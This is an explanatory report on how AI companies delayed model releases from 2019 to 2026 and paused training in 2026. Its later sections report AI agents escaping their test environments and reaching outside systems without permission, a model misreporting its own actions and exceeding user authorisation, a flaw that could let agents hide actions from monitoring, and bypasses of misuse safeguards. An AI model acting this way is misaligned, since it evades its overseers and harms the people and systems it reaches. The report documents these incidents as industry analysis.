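The heads of the leading companies have said repeatedly that they would like to go slower. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered "I would prefer that", according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. But Amodei said they could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and Hassabis said slowing down "would require some coordination", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

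Hassabis later proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports. In September he said Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", but he promised to match only the step involving evaluators. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

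Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have not agreed to do the same thing. Musk's version would let research continue at full speed inside the companies, and Hassabis's would begin only after a standards body had found a serious risk. Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress but says pacing does not mean halting training. In these statements, none of them names a date, a capability or a training run at which everyone would stop, so a company that continued would not be breaking a commitment.

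The conditions also become harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer will stop only if three American rivals do, and thinks each has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all three stop is only 51 per cent. If the developer also requires two Chinese developers to stop, and gives each an even chance of doing so, the chance that all five stop is 13 per cent. Evaluators inside every company could raise these chances, but so far they have the necessary access at one company at most.

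Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to settle the details among themselves. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety without the government taking part. Constantin notes that the European Union could not easily offer the same, because it abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004 and its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

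One forum commenter suggested a way for chief executives to get around the fear of speaking first. Each would have a private button to press when they were worried enough to discuss a pause but not enough to pause alone. The system would connect those who pressed it only if there were at least two. Lawyers might still object to the conversation that followed.

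## Models held back from release, 2019 to 2026

Several leading AI companies have delayed a release without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The delays lasted from a few weeks to about three years, and the developer usually kept using or improving the model privately. They are therefore better evidence of how rivals respond to a competitor's caution than of what a training pause would do.

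### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of web text that could continue almost any passage coherently. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said the company was withholding the trained model because it feared malicious uses, such as fake news and spam, and was publishing a much smaller version instead. In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, putting out larger and larger versions while it studied how people might misuse them. The first version was 8 per cent of the full size and the second about a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. A half-size version followed in August. The full model came out on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

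Some outsiders followed OpenAI in holding models back. Hugging Face built a chatbot on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large model, according to OpenAI's six-month review. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his version, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI.

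In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a replica of OpenAI's full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. People could therefore get a replica elsewhere for roughly the last ten weeks of OpenAI's delay. When OpenAI released the original, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

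OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it had no product to sell. The company said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The replica had been available for over two months by then, so the original fear was probably exaggerated.

### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public demonstration. Executives refused, saying the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

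Google also had business reasons to wait. A chatbot that invents facts could damage the reputation of Google's search engine, and one that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company's reputation was at greater risk than a start-up's, according to CNBC.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company wanted more internal testing and feared starting a dangerous race. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, when the model was no longer so far ahead of the systems already on sale.

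OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Google and Anthropic were still holding back their own chatbots. According to The New York Times, it did so partly because some of its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. The restraint of Google and Anthropic had not reassured OpenAI, which could see that others were able to build chatbots but couldn't know how long they would hold them back.

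Google gave up waiting within weeks and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It opened Bard to the public in March, using a version of LaMDA. After Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Because of its caution, Google had lost the chance to be first with a product it had been able to build for years. In 2024 it brought Shazeer and De Freitas back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

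By waiting to release Claude, Anthropic probably lost much of the consumer market, which ChatGPT came to dominate. The wait may have postponed the chatbot race by about half a year, from mid-2022 to the end of November. That estimate assumes Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, though hardly anyone had heard of Anthropic. Google, with its billions of users, could have started the race much earlier, so its wait probably delayed the race by longer. Neither company could prolong the delay once OpenAI was ready to release a chatbot.

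### GPT-4 and the forecasters

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and dangers, OpenAI wrote that it used the time for safety research and testing. One reason it gave was "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would intensify racing, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner.

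OpenAI hired expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and pricing of the launch would affect that risk. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the launch less than it had GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the six months. The system card adds that quiet publicity has a limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. OpenAI had presumably learned this from ChatGPT, which it had launched only as a research preview.

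OpenAI could probably have followed the forecasters' advice without losing its lead. Waiting six more months would have moved the release to September 2023, and by then no rival had released a model generally considered GPT-4's equal. The wait would still have cost OpenAI half a year of revenue from its best model, and OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft, its largest investor, to wait too. Microsoft had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, five weeks before the official launch, so even the seven-month delay was only partial.

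OpenAI also concluded in the system card that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. If so, delaying the release would have slowed foreign developers by giving their customers and investors less reason to hurry, even if the developers learned nothing technical from GPT-4.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

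Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

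Anthropic restricted the model to organisations that would use it to repair such flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

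By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This figure overstates how much safer the software had become, because checking, reporting and repairing the flaws took longer than finding them. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

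#### How soon rivals matched it

OpenAI was selling a model of similar ability to the public within about two months of the announcement. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest isolated hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also describes a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would perform against well-protected companies.

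AISI thinks these abilities came from general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, keeping Mythos from rivals could not have stopped them from developing the same abilities, because they only had to keep improving their own models.

AISI's researchers took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's misuse safeguards that worked on every harmful cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm whether the final version worked. Glasswing's partners may therefore have had much less of a head start over determined attackers than Anthropic intended.

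Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, an open model, followed in September. It can also build complete cyberattacks on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but an American government centre had already published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, but at least two had one in less than six.

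#### What the delay cost

Amodei's estimate that the delay used up much of a several-month lead comes from his October reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic. Constantin reports that the delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

The claim is plausible for products. If Anthropic had started selling Mythos in February, it would probably have had the strongest hacking and programming model on the market for two or three months before GPT-5.5 arrived. Instead, GPT-5.5 went on sale before any Mythos-class model from Anthropic. Anthropic lost much less ground in research, because its own staff kept using Mythos.

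Holding back Mythos did no visible damage to Anthropic's finances either. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models and released new versions of them, and its valuation overtook OpenAI's, though the company might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. The attention Mythos attracted may also have helped the company. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* predicted that the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration after the Pentagon dispute.

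#### How governments reacted

Officials responded quickly. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the new risks, and the head of the International Monetary Fund said "time is not our friend", according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Anthropic also briefed the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes the White House as "racing to deal with the situation" after ignoring earlier warnings.

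These reactions support the forum writers' belief that governments pay attention when a company holds back a model. But the officials wanted banks and software companies to protect themselves, and did not ask AI developers to slow down.

On 9 June Anthropic released the underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Vetted customers got the fuller version, Mythos 5. Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

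Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique revealed only minor flaws, which models already on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find without it. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The order was in one way stricter than Anthropic's own delay, because some of its staff also lost access. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Anthropic, which had told the government how dangerous its model could be, was the first to lose its product, though OpenAI soon faced restrictions on GPT-5.6.

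### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1

OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but restricted its cyber abilities. The company's *Path to Astra* named it the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest danger rating in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber abilities. This costs OpenAI some sales to security firms, but it can sell the rest of the model to everyone else. The restriction does not slow OpenAI's research.

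OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it cancelled the model's release, which it had planned for October through ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It misreported its own actions more often and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised.

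OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a day later. Schenck (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that OpenAI says Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the cost.

OpenAI also kept the shelved model's base to train further for later versions, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. Investors seem to have tolerated the delay. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when the new model came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

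GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had delayed one model for safety reasons. Within two months, it released another that it considered more dangerous in this respect, with closer monitoring and tighter filters.

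Anthropic feared what customers would do with Mythos, so withholding it from them addressed the danger directly. OpenAI was concerned about how GPT-6.1 Astra itself behaved. A model that hides its actions or exceeds its permissions can also do so inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown. Cancelling a release does not reduce that danger unless the company also limits its own use of the model.

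### The cases compared

| Model | What the developer held back | How long | Stated reason | What rivals did meanwhile | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger versions | Nearly 9 months | Misuse, such as fake news | Some withheld similar models; others published a replica after 6 months | Little |
| Google's chatbots | Public access to Meena and LaMDA | About 3 years | Safety and fairness | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | First place in chatbots; key engineers |
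| First Claude | The whole model | About a year | Testing; fear of starting a race | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Probably much of the consumer market |
| GPT-4 | The whole model, except in Bing | About 7 months | Safety work; fear of acceleration | Google hurried to launch Bard | Some months of revenue, but no loss of the lead |
| Claude Mythos | General access | About 4 months | Cyberattacks | OpenAI sold a model of similar ability | Much of a product lead, by Amodei's estimate |
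| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | Since September 2026 | Cyberattacks | Anthropic sold restricted and public versions of its own models | Some sales to security firms |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Never released; successor out 7 weeks after the cancellation | Deception; exceeding permissions | Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | A few weeks without a new flagship |

In each of these cases, at least one main rival did not wait for the developer to be ready. Other groups most clearly followed a developer's example with GPT-2, and they were mostly researchers with little money at stake. Developers lost the least by delaying when they were far ahead, as OpenAI was with GPT-4, or had other models to sell, as both companies did in 2026.

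### Whether a release delay slows capability

Delaying a model's release hardly slows the developer's own research if its staff keep using the model. The delay may even speed up research for a while, because serving customers takes computing power that research could use. Suppose a company uses 40 per cent of its computing power for research and would have to take a quarter of that to serve a new model. Release would leave 30 per cent for research, so holding the model back gives research a third more computing power than releasing it would. But the company also loses revenue that would have paid for more computers, so a delay of several years would probably slow its research.

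Mythos is the first withheld model that could do much of the research itself. GPT-2 could not help OpenAI build GPT-3. Anthropic attributed the advances behind Mythos to its human researchers, and thezvi noted in April that any effect of using Mythos would take some months to appear. METR later measured a speed-up at Anthropic, which fits that expectation, but Anthropic's staff were also using newer models by then, so the measurement does not show how much Mythos contributed.

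One developer's delay can still slow everyone else. The best evidence is ChatGPT's launch. Google had had the technology for almost three years, but released it only after OpenAI did, less than four months later. If OpenAI had waited too, Google might well have kept waiting. A delay matters most before anyone has shown the public what is possible. By 2026 every large developer was already racing, so holding back Mythos could not keep the others from starting.

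A developer that wants to warn the world about a model it is withholding also has to give up some of the slowdown it would get by keeping quiet. Rivals could not react to the first Claude's abilities because few people outside Anthropic had seen them. With Mythos, Anthropic published detailed results on the day it announced the restriction, so competitors learned what a larger model could do and had a target. Anthropic had a good reason to publish, since software companies would not have rushed to repair flaws they didn't believe existed.

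### Caution, limited computing power or marketing

Outsiders have suspected motives other than safety in most of the publicised cases. MIT Technology Review reported that critics called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" now meant "most powerful", and whether talk of danger hid a lack of computing power. Tech Trenches lists danger warnings from 2019 to 2026 and notes that every one in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. It acknowledges that the timing proves nothing about the companies' intentions. AI companies now launch products so often that almost any announcement would fall near a launch.

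The danger Anthropic described was real. Software maintainers confirmed and repaired the flaws Anthropic published, and AISI found that the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its earlier trend. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would quickly have backfired, because large technology and security companies were using the model. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, also accepted the company's reasons for restricting the model in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Nobody found a comparable danger in GPT-2.

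Even if the danger was real, Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos because it was short of computing power. After the free credits, it charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That is about three times what OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that Mythos was expensive to run. The Decoder raised a shortage of computing power as an explanation when Anthropic kept Mythos restricted even though GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. By then, withholding Mythos gave less protection than it had in early April but still saved as much computing power.

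A company that restricts a model out of caution should release it once its safeguards work, while a company short of computing power should release it once it has more chips or a cheaper version. In early June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet developed safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that many users found too broad. Anthropic may have settled for strong but imprecise safeguards, and outside testers had spent weeks trying to break them before the launch. But a new supply of chips could also explain the timing, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic divides its computing power.

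Marketing is a weaker explanation when a company says nothing or gives an embarrassing reason. Anthropic gained no publicity in 2022 from a model that few people knew about. OpenAI did little to make GPT-6.1 Astra more attractive by admitting that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, though the company may have wanted to look responsible after a summer of security incidents. Google's silence doesn't prove that it acted only out of caution, because keeping its chatbots private also protected its search business.

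A developer could make its motive for a delay easier to judge by stating in advance which test results would end it and letting an outside evaluator confirm those results. Anthropic's November hold on some newer models, which is to last until its misuse filters improve, would be a good first case.

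## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond holding back finished models and stopped some of their training. OpenAI paused twice, after AI agents it was training or testing escaped their closed environments and reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic paused some training in the summer after similar incidents. On 30 November it announced it had postponed work on its next model.

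The summer and September pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Models often run code or use the internet during RL, so they can do harm before training ends. In pretraining, a model mostly predicts text and has little opportunity to act. Pausing RL therefore helps a developer contain a model it already has, while postponing pretraining delays a more capable one.

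### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra, then unreleased, that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company told Axios it did this because it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

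The August post also disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company described this pause in the past tense, so it had apparently ended before rivals heard about it. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the post. While preparing Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Outsiders don't know when the large run was due to start, so they can't work out how long OpenAI delayed it.

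Much of OpenAI's work continued. The company later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research", and safety and alignment projects were the first to move to the new, more isolated systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

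Some of the disadvantages will outlast the pause. OpenAI now monitors every RL run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each word or part of a word it produces, and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could do about 17 per cent less of that work, while a rival that monitors less could use more of its chips for training and evaluation.

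### Anthropic's pause in the summer

Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also slowed down, pausing its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). About 150 product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features.

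The company did not announce this pause when it began, so rivals had no chance to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have paused some of the same kind of work in the same weeks without either knowing about the other's pause.

Both companies had just had serious security incidents, which gave them reason enough to pause, so nobody can tell how much the July employee letter contributed. Some people in the industry thought the letter had caused both pauses. Fortune reports that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether this was a "success story" for the letter and wanted the next pause to come before anyone lost control of a model.

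### OpenAI's wider pause in September

After another escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its defences and carry out further test attacks on them before restarting. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as OpenAI's second pause in three months.

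OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. The wider pause began later, so it was probably shorter than 11 days.

The announcement also leaves unclear whether pretraining stopped. The words "with tool-use" may apply only to inference (running a trained model), or also to training and evaluation. If they apply to all three, pretraining could have continued, because it normally involves no tools. OpenAI's restart announcement fits this reading, since it mentioned only RL training and internal inference.

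During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

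OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that had paused when OpenAI did and waited for news of the restart would have stayed paused that much longer than OpenAI. A developer that wants others to pause with it therefore has to report the end of its pause as promptly as the start.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic's delay in November differed from the earlier pauses because no incident forced it. Amodei announced it in his essay of 30 November, writing in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym that the company had "recently decided" to require its next generation of models to meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it had then reached. Anthropic therefore moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports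 that the company would postpone pretraining further if needed.

Anthropic wants to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without training it. The company has already found and repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

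Delaying development to improve security uses up some of a company's lead, but can also help preserve it. Suppose a company is 26 weeks ahead of a foreign rival, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival steals its next model and catches up. The company's expected lead is then 13 weeks. If it spends six weeks on security, it is only 20 weeks ahead, but its expected lead still rises if the work brings the chance of theft below 35 per cent. The company may still fall behind a domestic competitor that would not have stolen the model.

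Along with the delay, Anthropic announced that it had moved staff from capability and product work to safety and security, and had put some model launches on hold until its filters against misuse improve. Its smaller research projects and sales of its existing models continued.

According to Lotz, the experimental 14-day wait applies to any new model that "advances the frontier", and Amodei calls it a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

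The progress lost by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which staff can keep using. If the new model would make research k times as fast, a 14-day wait loses 14 × (1 − 1/k) days of progress. That is just over two days if the model would speed up research by a fifth, and seven days if it would double the speed.

The 14-day wait after each model would matter more if AI systems began to produce their successors very quickly, because it would limit a company to 26 generations a year even if training were instant. New generations currently take months, so the company is far from that limit. The company also decides which models advance the frontier and therefore have to wait.

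The table sets out the pauses of 2026.

| Developer and period | What stopped | What continued | Length | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Research that met the new security rules | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Unknown, because the planned start is not public | 18 August |
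| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks | End of August |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of the most capable models, and possibly all their training | Sales of existing models, and possibly pretraining | At most 11 days | Late September; the restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and sales | At least six weeks | 30 November |

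### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered within hours by proposing limits for every developer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

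Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand. They also presented the September pause as a sacrifice OpenAI had made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They said shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI did not present the pause as something rivals would follow voluntarily, so its conclusion was almost the opposite of the one that supporters of leading by example would like.

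The post leaves out the details that would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

They did suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. In general, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens.

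Companies can't easily compare their scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter. Both give the whole word a probability of one quarter, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second has a perplexity of 4.

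Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores are hard to compare between labs and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit based mainly on perplexity would restrict pretraining much more than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning was what OpenAI had to pause in the summer, and apparently again in September.

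### What rivals did during the pauses

None of the main rivals is known to have stopped training because another developer did. When OpenAI disclosed its August pause, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

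Several companies announced or released models during OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. OpenAI itself released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, two days before it resumed training its most capable models.

These launches are poor evidence of how rivals responded to the pause. Companies usually prepare a launch for weeks or months, so Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have launched even without the pause. If either had responded by buying more chips or cutting its testing short, the effect would have appeared later, and outsiders would have struggled to connect it to the pause. The November flagships from Google and OpenAI are also poor evidence of how rivals responded to Anthropic's delay, because both came out before Anthropic announced it.

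Google's and Meta's models also broke into other companies' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If either company paused training as a result, the pause did not become widely known. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore probably responding to their own incidents in the summer, and neither was necessarily following the other.

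### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has twice described what it lost, without giving a total. In August it wrote that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, has an interest in making its sacrifice look large.

Even if OpenAI's two pauses, which together lasted at most 25 days, had stopped all of its progress, the effect on rankings would be hard to detect. Four months of progress has recently raised scores on Epoch AI's index by about eight points, so 25 days would account for about 1.6 points, slightly more than the gap Epoch AI treats as a tie. By the same calculation, a complete six-week stop at Anthropic would account for just under three points.

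Nobody can say how much the pauses contributed to OpenAI's mixed results against Claude Fable 5.2 in November, because OpenAI had also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic might have taken the lead anyway.

The financial evidence is no clearer. In September Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The postponement came between the two pauses, and the incidents that led to them could also have made it a bad time to sell shares. OpenAI could still raise money privately in November.

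Anthropic's August disclosure did not prevent what KTVU calls the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced the November delay, though buying by index funds may explain that. There is no public evidence that either company lost many customers because of a pause. Any such loss would most likely appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it would have without the delay.

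### Whether Anthropic's delay was real

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start pretraining in November. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of their training anyway.

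The two possibilities would look much the same from outside. Suppose a company has one large cluster of chips and alternates between three months of pretraining and six weeks of RL. If it has just finished a pretraining run, it will not start another for six weeks, regardless of any safety concerns. But if it had chips ready for pretraining in November, it could use them during the delay for RL on existing models. It would then release better versions of those models sooner, and customers might not notice that the next generation was late. The announced delay would be false in the first case and real in the second, though even a real delay would slow the company's products by less than six weeks.

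The timing is another reason for suspicion. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and another commenter noted that the six weeks would end close to the start of a new Congress. Some investors may have expected delays after the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, in which case the company gave up less by announcing one.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else were in charge of it. The same complaint applies to Amodei, although he had announced a delay of his own. Both companies kept shipping products while their leaders called for restraint. This doesn't show that the training pauses were false, because a company can sell its existing models while it postpones the next one.

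RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, argued that Anthropic made a sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. Anthropic's defenders can point out that such a move is harder to fake than a date, since the researchers who have to change jobs can see it happen. But it is weaker evidence about the training schedule, because a company might move pretraining researchers when it has no run for them to work on.

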